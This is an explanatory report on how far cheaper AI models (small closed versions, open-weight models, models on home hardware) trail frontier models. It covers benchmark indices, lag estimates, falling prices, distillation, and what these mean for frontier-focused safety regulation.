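# Whether the capability gap between frontier and cheaper AI models matters for safety and policy

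## What counts as a frontier model, and what counts as a cheaper one?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. "General-purpose" means that a single model can write software, answer questions about chemistry, draft letters and operate a computer, whereas earlier AI systems mostly did one job each. In December 2026, the frontier includes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Many other models cost far less to use. Some people think these cheaper models hardly matter for safety because only the most capable models can do serious harm, and that laws and precautions should therefore focus on frontier models.

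"Frontier" describes a model's rank relative to others, so a model stops being frontier when better ones arrive. Statutes need a more stable definition, and most of those surveyed in Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* use the amount of computation that went into training. For questions about harm, the relevant measure is what the model can do.

### Parameters, compute, scaffolds and safeguards

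A modern AI model is a very long calculation with a huge number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its description page, *Kimi K3*. During training, software runs the model on billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the parameters after each error to make the next one smaller. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The first and largest stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

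Using a trained model is called inference, and the computation each use takes is called inference compute. It mattered little for years, until developers began training models to write out intermediate steps before answering and found that longer chains of steps often gave better answers. The same model can therefore perform at several levels, depending on how much computation the user pays for. A user can also have a model try a problem fifty times and keep the best attempt.

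A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools (such as a web browser), a memory and a sequence of steps to follow. It turns a model that only produces text into an agent that can pursue a goal for hours. A good scaffold can partly make up for a model's lack of ability. In *When will language models be good enough?*, Colin Raffel (2026) retells a programmer's story about asking one of Anthropic's Fable models to fix a simple fault in an app's display. The model built a framework for running the app and taking screenshots, then changed two lines. Raffel suspects that a weaker model with the right tools would have done the job better.

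Safeguards are measures that stop people from misusing a model. Developers build some into the model's parameters by training it to refuse certain requests. Others, such as filters, monitoring and account bans, are part of the service through which the developer sells access. Anyone who downloads a model gets the trained refusals but not the filters, monitoring or bans.

Most evidence about the capability gap between two models comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current models as "jagged", excellent on some hard tests and poor at some simple tasks, and warns that test results often overstate practical usefulness. How large the gap looks also depends on the benchmark. Anthropic sells Claude Opus 5.5 at half the price of Fable 5.2. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists scores of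 89.3% for Fable and 87.2% for Opus on a test of operating a computer, but 41.3% and 21.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects. Opus scores slightly higher than Fable on one rating of office work.

The capability gap is the difference between two models' scores on the same date. The lag is how much earlier the frontier reached the cheaper model's score. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best freely downloadable model 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December 2026.

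### Four kinds of cheaper model

A closed model runs only on servers that its developer controls or approves, and users send it requests over the internet. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, run them and modify them. *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard by Nathan Lambert (2026), reserves the term "open source" for models whose makers also publish the training data and code. Few makers do this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its data.

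The cheapest models that the big companies sell are small versions of their closed models. OpenAI charges a hundredth as much for GPT-6 Luna as for the larger GPT-6 Astra. The developer sees the requests, can block an account, and can alter or withdraw the model at any time. Users cannot remove the safeguards, though they can sometimes get round them by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Prices for these small models fall fast. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), OpenAI cut the price of an earlier Luna by roughly 80% in July 2026 but did not change the price of its most powerful model, while cheap Chinese open-weight models were putting pressure on the whole market.

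Kimi K3 is a large open-weight model. Moonshot AI cannot recall downloaded copies, and anyone who has the parameters can train away the model's refusals. Running the model is harder than obtaining it. Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes. Although the model uses only 104 billion parameters for each token, all 2.8 trillion must be loaded, which requires a rack of expensive chips. Most users therefore rent such a model from a hosting company, which can filter and log requests much as a closed developer does. A customer who dislikes one host's rules can switch to another, or rent chips and run the model privately.

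When a small model runs on the user's own machine, not even a hosting company sees the requests. *Small models, big threats*, a 2026 paper by Prateek Puri of the research institute RAND, sets the cutoff for small models at 30 billion parameters. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, such a model takes up 60 gigabytes. Quantization, which stores each parameter less precisely, reduces that to about 15 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on a good home graphics card. Removing the safeguards also takes less hardware than it does with a much larger model like Kimi K3. *Open-weight models*, an overview page by the research group Epoch AI, reports the group's August 2025 finding that models fit for consumer hardware match the frontier's performance within a year.

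Last year's best model can still be expensive. Claude Opus 4.5, among the strongest models of late 2025, still cost $5 per million tokens of input and $25 per million of output in Anthropic's price list for 31 August, *Claude Model Pricing* (2026). (A token is a fragment of text, about three-quarters of an English word.) Last year's ability does become cheap, usually in a newer and smaller model. Michael Watkins (2026), in *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up*, calls this "model-year" pricing, after the car trade. Companies also retire closed models, whereas an open-weight model remains available for as long as anyone keeps a copy. *AI API Pricing October 2026*, an anonymous price guide, gives 15 June 2026 as the retirement date of Claude Opus 4, then little more than a year old, and Anthropic's August list no longer includes it.

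*Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026), by the billing company Solvimon, compares costs for a hypothetical monthly workload of 30 million input tokens and 30 million output tokens. The table applies the list prices of each kind of model to that workload.

| Kind | Examples | Who controls it | Can a user remove the safeguards? | Cost of the month's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model, for comparison | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | The developer | No | $1,440 |
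| Small version of a closed model | GPT-6 Luna; Claude Haiku 4.5 | The developer | No | $18; $180 |
| Large open-weight model | Kimi K3.1 Pro; Kimi K3 | Whoever runs it, often a hosting company | Yes, with one's own copy | $360; $540 |
| Small model on one's own machine | gpt-oss-20b | The machine's owner | Yes | Hardware and electricity (about $13 through a hosting company) |
| Last year's best | Claude Opus 4.5 | The developer, if closed | No, if closed | $900 |

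These figures are rough. Solvimon points out that newer Claude models break the same text into about 30% more tokens, which makes Opus 4.5 about as expensive as its successor Opus 5.5. The price of a token is also an imperfect guide to the price of a finished job. The software company Larridin cites an estimate by the consultancy Gartner that agents may use five to thirty times as many tokens as an ordinary chatbot.

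### The claim in two forms

The strong form of the claim is that cheaper models are useful only for trivial tasks. If that were true, they would presumably be useless for serious crime too, and there would be little more to discuss.

No prominent researcher, company or official seems to argue in print that cheaper models can handle only trivial tasks, though some sources make milder claims. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert expects businesses to increasingly adopt open models for repetitive automation. Gartner, as cited by Larridin, advises sending routine work to small models and keeping frontier models for complex reasoning. Fast Company Middle East reports that some observers think it is an exaggeration to call the gap imperceptible. Repetitive work isn't necessarily trivial, however, and can be consequential, as when a fraudster sends ten thousand tailored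 emails.

The strong form was easier to believe in 2023. The research firm SemiAnalysis averaged scores on four benchmarks, with the best result at the time on each set to 100. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7, and Llama-2-70B, the leading open-weight challenger, scored 39.9. In 2026, Anthropic itself recommends starting with the half-price Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and office work. Raffel cites many reports that open-weight models running on modest home hardware are nearly as useful for coding assistance as the frontier models of late 2025. The strong form therefore now looks false, even before considering misuse.

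The weaker form has serious defenders, who accept that cheaper models can do harm but argue that the harms that justify special regulation require frontier ability. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an early and clear statement of this position from autumn 2024, urged governments to test the most advanced models for dangers that might soon emerge, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon, and to leave smaller developers alone. It conceded that racial bias and non-consensual sexual imagery need other remedies. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), proposed pre-emptive rules for the most sophisticated systems and noted that identity fraud and distributing child sexual abuse material are already illegal. Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation in 2026, wants frontier laws to cover a relatively small number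 of models that could cause mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, with separate laws for discrimination and surveillance.

Anthropic puts something like the weaker form into practice. When its safeguards flag a request to Fable 5.2 about cybersecurity or biology, an older, less capable Opus model usually answers instead. But the company also restricts Claude Sonnet 5.5, which costs a quarter as much as Fable. Security teams must apply to use it for advanced cyber work.

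Puri disagrees, arguing that protections built around high-compute models leave "serious security holes" when it comes to small ones. The paper estimates the computing power needed for disinformation, targeted email fraud, voice cloning and faked images, and finds that nearly all the campaigns it studies could run on consumer-grade hardware. Puri admits that nobody has fully proved that models under 30 billion parameters are good enough to carry them out. Even if they are, a defender of the weaker form could reply that these are largely the harms that Ball and Ramakrishnan would leave to ordinary law. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about which harms deserve special rules.

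The weaker form is also ambiguous. "Frontier ability" can mean whatever the best models can do at the moment, or it can mean a fixed level of skill, such as the level at which a model really helps an amateur make a weapon. The best models reach a fixed level first and cheaper ones follow, so a rule that covers only the current leaders would apply to the first dangerous models but not to the cheaper ones that later match them. Transformer's article acknowledges that dangerous capabilities will probably trickle down to smaller models, but it addresses only how governments should notice those capabilities when they first emerge.

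### Being behind and being good enough

A cheaper model can be worse than the frontier and still be good enough to help someone cause a particular harm. People often compare it with the frontier and assume that this also settles whether it is good enough. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a ladder leading up to a gate, with the harm behind it. Every would-be attacker already has some rungs from training, money or equipment, and a model adds more. The model is good enough for that harm if the combined rungs reach the gate.

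Suppose a crime takes ten steps. A beginner can do four of them alone, a frontier model would help with six more, and a cheaper model would help with four more. The beginner succeeds with the frontier model but falls two steps short with the cheaper one, so the gap between the models decides the outcome. A trained person who can do six steps alone succeeds with either model, and so does the beginner if the crime takes only eight steps. The gap between the models is two steps in all three cases, but it affects the outcome only in the first. Real steps are less interchangeable than this, since even a model that explains a laboratory procedure perfectly doesn't provide a laboratory.

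"Uplift", the usual measure of a model's contribution to misuse, is how much better a person does with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. It depends on the user as well as the model, so a model that trails the leaders badly can give a novice more uplift than a model that tops every benchmark gives an expert.

Buyers of AI already reason this way. In *Are the US' AI models better than China's?*, Jeffrey Wu (2026) argues that the answer may not matter when Chinese models are cheap enough and good enough for mass adoption. Mozilla roughly estimates that either an open or a closed model is good enough for tasks under eight hours long. Lambert writes in his newsletter, Interconnects, that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, while the cost of any given task collapses once an open model can do it.

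Criminals can make the same calculation. Raffel mentions a recently developed AI worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer, which apparently relied on a rather mediocre local model inside a sophisticated scaffold. But some harms require beating an opponent, and then having a weaker model can matter. If the owners of a network use a frontier model to find and repair its flaws, a model that could once break in may no longer be able to.

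## How far behind are cheaper models?

On tests of general ability, the best open-weight models trail the best closed models by about three to six months. On tests with secret questions, the lag is about eight to ten months. Models that run on a home graphics card trail by six months to a little over a year. The small versions of closed models, which most comparisons leave out, range from level with the frontier to fifteen months behind it. All these figures depend heavily on how the lag is measured, and most of them probably understate it.

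### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is a poor way to measure how far one model lags behind another. Once the best models score close to 100%, it can't show further improvement, and newer benchmarks can't be used to compare older models that were never tested on them. Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to put models from different years on one scale. It draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind funded the paper that explains the method, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and some DeepMind researchers co-wrote it, but Epoch controls the index.

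The method comes from educational testing, where examiners often have to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model gets one number, its capability. Each benchmark gets two: a difficulty, and a slope, which describes how sharply scores rise as models pass that difficulty. Together they give the score a model should get:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Software finds the combination of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduces all the recorded scores. If models tested on two benchmarks did much worse on the second, the second is estimated to be harder, and a model tested only on the second gets a higher capability estimate than the same score on the first would give it. Epoch AI compares the result to chess, where players and puzzles can both have ratings.

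The same gap in ability produces different gaps in test scores depending on a benchmark's slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and the puzzle test ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. For a model eight points lower, the formula gives 43% and 33%, a drop of 16 percentage points on WeirdML and 39 on ARC-AGI. Between models at 167 and 175, the difference on ARC-AGI would be less than one percentage point, since both would score about 99% or more. A gap in scores can therefore seem to close simply because the test has become too easy.

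The ECI has no ceiling, and its zero point is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Epoch notes that when the index launched, a gain of five points went with roughly a doubling of a model's "time horizon". The evaluation group METR defines this as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. If that relationship still holds, a model eight points ahead can handle tasks about three times as long.

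Epoch publishes a 90% interval with each score, and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, improved the statistical method behind those intervals. Scores also change slightly, sometimes by a point or two, whenever Epoch refits the index with new results. A high score doesn't mean that a model can do a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

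### Large open-weight models

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months, or about 7 ECI points, since January 2023. For the first five months of 2026, it found a lag of four months, or 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points.

The four-month figure rests on a lenient rule. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated every score each time. If the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples, Epoch counted it as having plausibly caught up, so an open-weight model can count as level with a closed model that is probably still better. When Epoch required the open-weight model's own score to be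 higher, the lag grew to six months. Epoch finds the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. At that rate, an 8-point gap amounts to about seven months of progress, which is closer to the stricter figure.

Raschka's December 2026 estimates use a different scale, the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Raschka counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score and the release of the open model's weights. By that count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. Raschka gives 93 days for 3 December, 29 days later, because a model's lag is shortest at release and grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on the same date.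 At their releases, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95, which doesn't look like a steady trend in either direction.

SemiAnalysis concludes that the time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones halves with each era of language models. It divides the history of these models into three eras, chooses benchmarks suited to each, and counts the time from an era's first leading closed model to the open-weight model that matched it. In the era of reasoning models, this took 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months. Three eras is a small sample, however, and the result depends on which model one takes as the start of each era.

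The choice of index can matter more than any of this. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) measured Kimi K3 on two indices in July. It was about a month and a half behind on Artificial Analysis's better-known Intelligence Index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI, or 6.1 months when comparing trend lines for American and Chinese models. scaling01 trusts the ECI more because Artificial Analysis sets its weights by hand, gives 58% of the weight to agentic work and short coding problems, and ignores how difficult each benchmark is. The indices still disagreed in the autumn. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the model scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, while Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each scored 53. On that index, only Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead of the best open-weight model.

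### Models that fit on one graphics card

For its August 2025 estimate, Epoch AI calculated the largest model that fits in the memory of a top gaming card with its parameters stored at 4 bits. The limit was 28 billion parameters for Nvidia's RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. Models within these limits lagged the frontier by 6.3 months on the Intelligence Index and by a little over 7 months on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, two tests of academic knowledge and reasoning. The lag was 12.4 months on LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Epoch warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. The longer lag on LM Arena is consistent with this, though user votes are also an imperfect measure.

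More recent ECI scores point to the upper end of the range or beyond it. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model from April 2026, scores 145.0. OpenAI's o3 was the first model to reach that level, a year earlier in April 2025. Google's Gemma 4 31B, also from April 2026, scores 142.4, which the frontier had passed more than fifteen months earlier.

### Small versions of closed models

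Most comparisons are between open and closed models, so they leave out the small models that the big companies sell. The ECI covers many of these small models. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026 and its smallest version, GPT-5.4 nano, twelve days later. In Epoch AI's May table, GPT-5.4 scores 156.1 and nano 146.2, a gap of 9.9 points.

One way to convert the gap in points into months is to divide it by the frontier's rate of improvement. That gives roughly eight months: 8.5 at 14 points a year, or 7.9 at 15 points a year, the rate from a fit that starts in April 2024. The other way is to find when the frontier first reached nano's level. That happened with o3, which scores 147.3 and came out in April 2025, eleven months before nano.

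Most of the difference comes from starting at GPT-5.4, which was not the frontier. GPT-5.4 Pro came out on the same day and scores higher, and in Epoch AI's September data, GPT-5.4 sits about two points below the trend line for frontier models. Measured from that line, nano was 12.4 points behind, or about ten and a half months. The last half month arises because the frontier moves in jumps. The trend line reaches nano's level at the start of May 2025, but o3 came out in mid-April, ahead of the trend. Dividing by the trend shows how far nano trails GPT-5.4, while the look-up shows how long ago a model as capable as nano first became available. The second figure is the lag in the strict sense and is usually more useful for questions about harm.

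Neither answer is precise. The May intervals are 142.7 to 153.8 for nano, 144.2 to 154.3 for o3 and 153.4 to 164.0 for GPT-5.4. The nano and o3 intervals overlap almost entirely, so it is unclear which of the two is better. If nano's true score were at the bottom of its interval, the look-up would give o1, from December 2024, and a lag of fifteen months. If it were at the top, the look-up would give GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, and a lag of three months. The September intervals are much narrower: 144.2 to 148.0 for nano, 145.3 to 148.5 for o3 and 154.6 to 158.4 for GPT-5.4. They put nano's lag between about seven and eleven and a half months if the other models' scores are held fixed.

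The same look-up works for other small models. The table uses the September scores.

| Small model | Released | ECI | Points behind the best model then available | First frontier model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 146.4 | 0.7 | o3, the same day | None |
| GPT-5 nano | August 2025 | 141.1 | 8.9 | o1, December 2024 | 8 months |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 143.0 | 7.3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 6.5 months |
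| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | 149.3 | 9.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 7 months |
| GPT-5.4 nano | March 2026 | 146.3 | 12.3 | o3, April 2025 | 11 months |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 2026 | 156.2 | 6.3 | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 5 months |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | July 2026 | 145.2 | 17.3 | o3, April 2025 | 15 months |

"Small versions" evidently differ widely in how far they trail the frontier. GPT-5.6 Luna was roughly as close to the frontier as the best open-weight models, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, released within two weeks of Luna, was three times as far behind. GPT-5.4 nano was about level with the Qwen model that runs on a home graphics card, scoring 146.3 against 145.0, with overlapping intervals. Both were available that spring, but only GPT-5.4 nano was subject to OpenAI's filters and account bans.

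### Public and private benchmarks

Because the questions in a public benchmark are available to anyone, a developer can train a model on them, or on close imitations, and raise its score without improving its other abilities as much. SemiAnalysis describes this as easy, and Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models do it more aggressively than developers of closed models. If so, the ECI overstates how capable open-weight models are compared with closed ones.

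Private benchmarks, whose makers keep the questions secret, offer a check. The lag is the time between a closed model first passing a given score on a benchmark and an open-weight model passing the same score. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several such scores in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Across 17 benchmarks in the first half of 2026, the lag was roughly 4 to 6 months on the nine public ones and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones. On both kinds, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since, which fits poorly with the halving SemiAnalysis describes.

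Some of the difference between public and private results may be an artefact of the private tests. People who run these tests avoid sending their questions to a Chinese developer's own servers, so they use other hosting companies, which sometimes run open models badly. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, one of the private tests, which could have raised closed models' scores. Private tests also focus on certain subjects, especially abstract reasoning. But practical experience supports the private scores. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's own set of benchmarks, yet the firm's staff still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it. For misuse, the private figure is probably the better guide, since an attacker's problem is unlikely to resemble a public test question.

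### Unreleased models, elicitation and long tasks

The lags above are measured from a closed model's public release, but the model often exists months earlier. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, according to scaling01. The company announced it on 7 April and released Fable 5, which scaling01 believes is a smaller model derived from it, on 9 June. SemiAnalysis estimates that up to 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and Fable's release, and notes that OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days in 2022 and 2023. Counting from the end of training would add months to most of the lags.

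Unreleased models matter most when estimating how long cheaper models will take to reach today's frontier, which these figures don't show. scaling01 put Mythos Preview at about 161 on the ECI and projected in July that Chinese models would reach that score in March 2027, eleven months after Mythos Preview was announced, with a range of roughly nine to fourteen months. They may have caught up sooner. On the scale that Raschka uses, Kimi K3.1 Pro was already ahead of Fable 5 when Kimi's weights were released in November. If Fable 5 is about as capable as Mythos Preview, as scaling01 estimates, that was seven months after the announcement, though the two scales are different.

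Elicitation, the effort a tester puts into drawing out a model's full ability, can shift a score by as much as the lags between models. In Epoch AI's October 2025 data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138.0 when it answered directly and 142.4 when it could use up to 32,000 tokens for reasoning. The frontier usually takes nearly four months to gain those 4.4 points. Letting one model reason for longer than the other can therefore make a lag appear or disappear. scaling01 argues that testers rarely pay for any model's maximum performance, and that this hides part of the frontier's lead. It can also hide what a cheaper model could do for someone willing to spend heavily on it.

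A general score also averages over different skills. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the ECI but trails by 164 to 167 on software engineering. The lag of open-weight models also varies by skill. Epoch AI estimates it at four months for general ability, six to seven months on cyber tasks, and about seven months on a test of furniture assembly from photographs. On FrontierMath, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older.

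Long tasks may widen the gap further, since a small early error can spoil hours of later work. That may be why Claude Opus 5.5 nearly matches Fable 5.2 at operating a computer but falls far behind it on freelance projects. Comparable figures for open-weight models are scarce. Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's tests, similar to that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out more than eight months earlier. On the ECI, Kimi K2 Thinking lagged by less than seven months.

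## Why do cheaper models catch up, and will they keep doing so?

Cheaper models catch up mainly because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Cheaper chips and competition between companies also help. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The same improvements also let the richest developers build more capable models, so the frontier advances while others reach its earlier level. Cheaper models will probably keep reaching any fixed level of ability, but the gap between them and the frontier won't necessarily close, since it shrinks to nothing on some measures and grows without limit on others.

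### The falling price of a given score

In *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), Epoch AI calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score at different dates on each of five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by an average of 47% a quarter from 2023, or about 13-fold a year.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. A model in OpenAI's o3 series, released in January 2025, could score 75% at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop. Prices fell faster in mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) than in games (7- to 10-fold). They fell fastest, 75-fold a year, just after a model first reached a given score, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year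 two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition removes it.

Other estimates are lower. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, looked only at models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, and found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Economists who track prices across the whole market find even slower declines. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that the price per token, at constant capability, falls 71% a year, while Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates about 40%.

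| Estimate | What it tracks | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | From 2023 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a fixed score among the best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | List price per token at constant capability, weighted by use | February 2024 to October 2026 | 3.4-fold |
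| Zhu | List price per token at constant capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

Someone choosing a model for a crime can pick the cheapest one that is capable enough, so the larger figures are more relevant to misuse. But Zhu's results are a reason not to assume that prices fall steadily. Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026, and Zhu could not establish any fall in the price of a completed task. However, the data on completed tasks cover only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch's lowest prices, and Zhu says they cannot be used to test Epoch's result.

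Both market studies found that the prices of existing models hardly change. Ability becomes cheaper when a new model offers more for a similar price. That model may well come from a frontier developer, which is why Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks people overestimate the threat from open models. GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in the 725-fold example, is closed, so OpenAI can still filter users' requests.

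### Better training methods and cheaper chips

Gundlach and colleagues compared open-weight models with the whole market to separate the causes of the price fall. Any hosting company can offer an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year across all models and 4.6-fold among open-weight ones. The ratio of the two, about 1.15, is a rough estimate of the effect of shrinking profit margins. The price of a given level of chip performance falls 30% a year, which accounts for a factor of 1.43. That leaves a factor of 3.2 for "algorithmic progress", meaning any improvement that lets a model do the same task with less computation. On competition mathematics, the factors were 2.5 for margins, 1.43 for chips and 3.3 for algorithms. These estimates are highly uncertain, with a 90% interval of 2.4- to 11.5-fold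 for the total fall on GPQA Diamond.

Training has become more efficient at a similar pace. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, examined 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and estimated how much of each model's MMLU-Pro score came from its training compute, its release date and the company that made it. The compute needed to reach a given score fell 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. That figure covers only improvements shared across the field, such as better model designs. With each company's own techniques included, the compute a major developer needed for a low score of 15% fell 50-fold.

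Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the performance of frontier models to compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold over the period. Better techniques did much more for small models, where companies used them to match earlier scores at lower cost. Cheaper models can therefore improve very quickly without overtaking the frontier.

Chips contribute less than algorithms, though the usual figures may understate their contribution to running agents. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the industry's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The higher figure accounts for memory and communication between chips. Both figures include growth in chip sales, so neither measures a fall in price. But the difference between them suggests that newer chips suit agents better than their raw computing capacity would imply.

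### Distillation, compression and longer reasoning

In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers, often with the reasoning that led to them, and trains a smaller or weaker model to reproduce them. The weaker model can acquire abilities that took far more computation to develop the first time. This is one reason training compute is an awkward basis for law. Large companies distil their own models into smaller versions, and a competitor can distil a strong model by paying for its outputs.

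It is unclear how much of the catching up comes from distillation. Gundlach and colleagues count it as part of algorithmic progress, while Mertens and colleagues include the use of "teacher models" among the advantages of particular companies. Price data provide some indirect evidence. The cost of achieving a score in the highest range on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest range. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that distillation may be one reason, since developers may use it more for highly capable models, but a brief price premium on new abilities would produce a similar pattern. Because distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, it can bring followers close to the frontier quickly but does less to help them pass it.

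Compression reduces the memory or computation a model needs to run. Quantization saves memory by rounding the parameters, which helps explain why models on home graphics cards trail the frontier by a year or less in Epoch AI's estimate. A "mixture of experts" saves computation by dividing the model into many sub-networks and using a small component to choose a few of them for each token. This lets Kimi K3 use less than 4% of its parameters at a time. According to Gundlach and colleagues, mixture-of-experts models offered the best value among open-weight models at medium and high prices in November 2025. Dense models, which use every parameter for every token, were better value only at the lowest prices, and their scores levelled off at about 60% on GPQA Diamond. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of mixtures of experts, because these models tend to be newer and to include other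 improvements.

Longer reasoning improves results for those who can pay for it. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that scores improved only about half as fast once they held the cost of running the test constant. On mathematics and software engineering, extra spending explained much less of the progress. The cost of matching the best score at the time rose 3- to 18-fold a year. OpenAI spent about $3,000 a task running o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI.

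The owner of a cheap model can buy some extra ability in the same way. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, 50 attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^50). Real attempts often repeat the same mistake, which lowers that chance, and extra attempts help only when the user can recognise a correct answer. A good scaffold can improve results further by testing each attempt and passing the errors back to the model. Anyone can combine a published scaffold with an open-weight model, but companies can keep their best scaffolds private.

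### Why the leaders usually meet a dangerous ability first

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. Training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys more performance. A company that spends $100 million on training every year gets a better model each time.

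Suppose a dangerous ability appears once a model passes a certain level of performance. A large company, a medium-sized company and a university laboratory each train models on constant budgets. As training becomes more efficient, all three produce better models. The large company reaches the dangerous level first, then the medium-sized company, then the laboratory. By then, the large company's models have improved further and may have a second dangerous ability that the others lack.

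The leading developers' head start gives society warning of a danger only if those developers look for it. Pilz and colleagues point out that a developer's tests may miss an ability that is discovered only after many people have the model. The leading developers also aren't always the first to reach an ability. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3, a language model from the same year, so a specialised biological model could be dangerous without being large.

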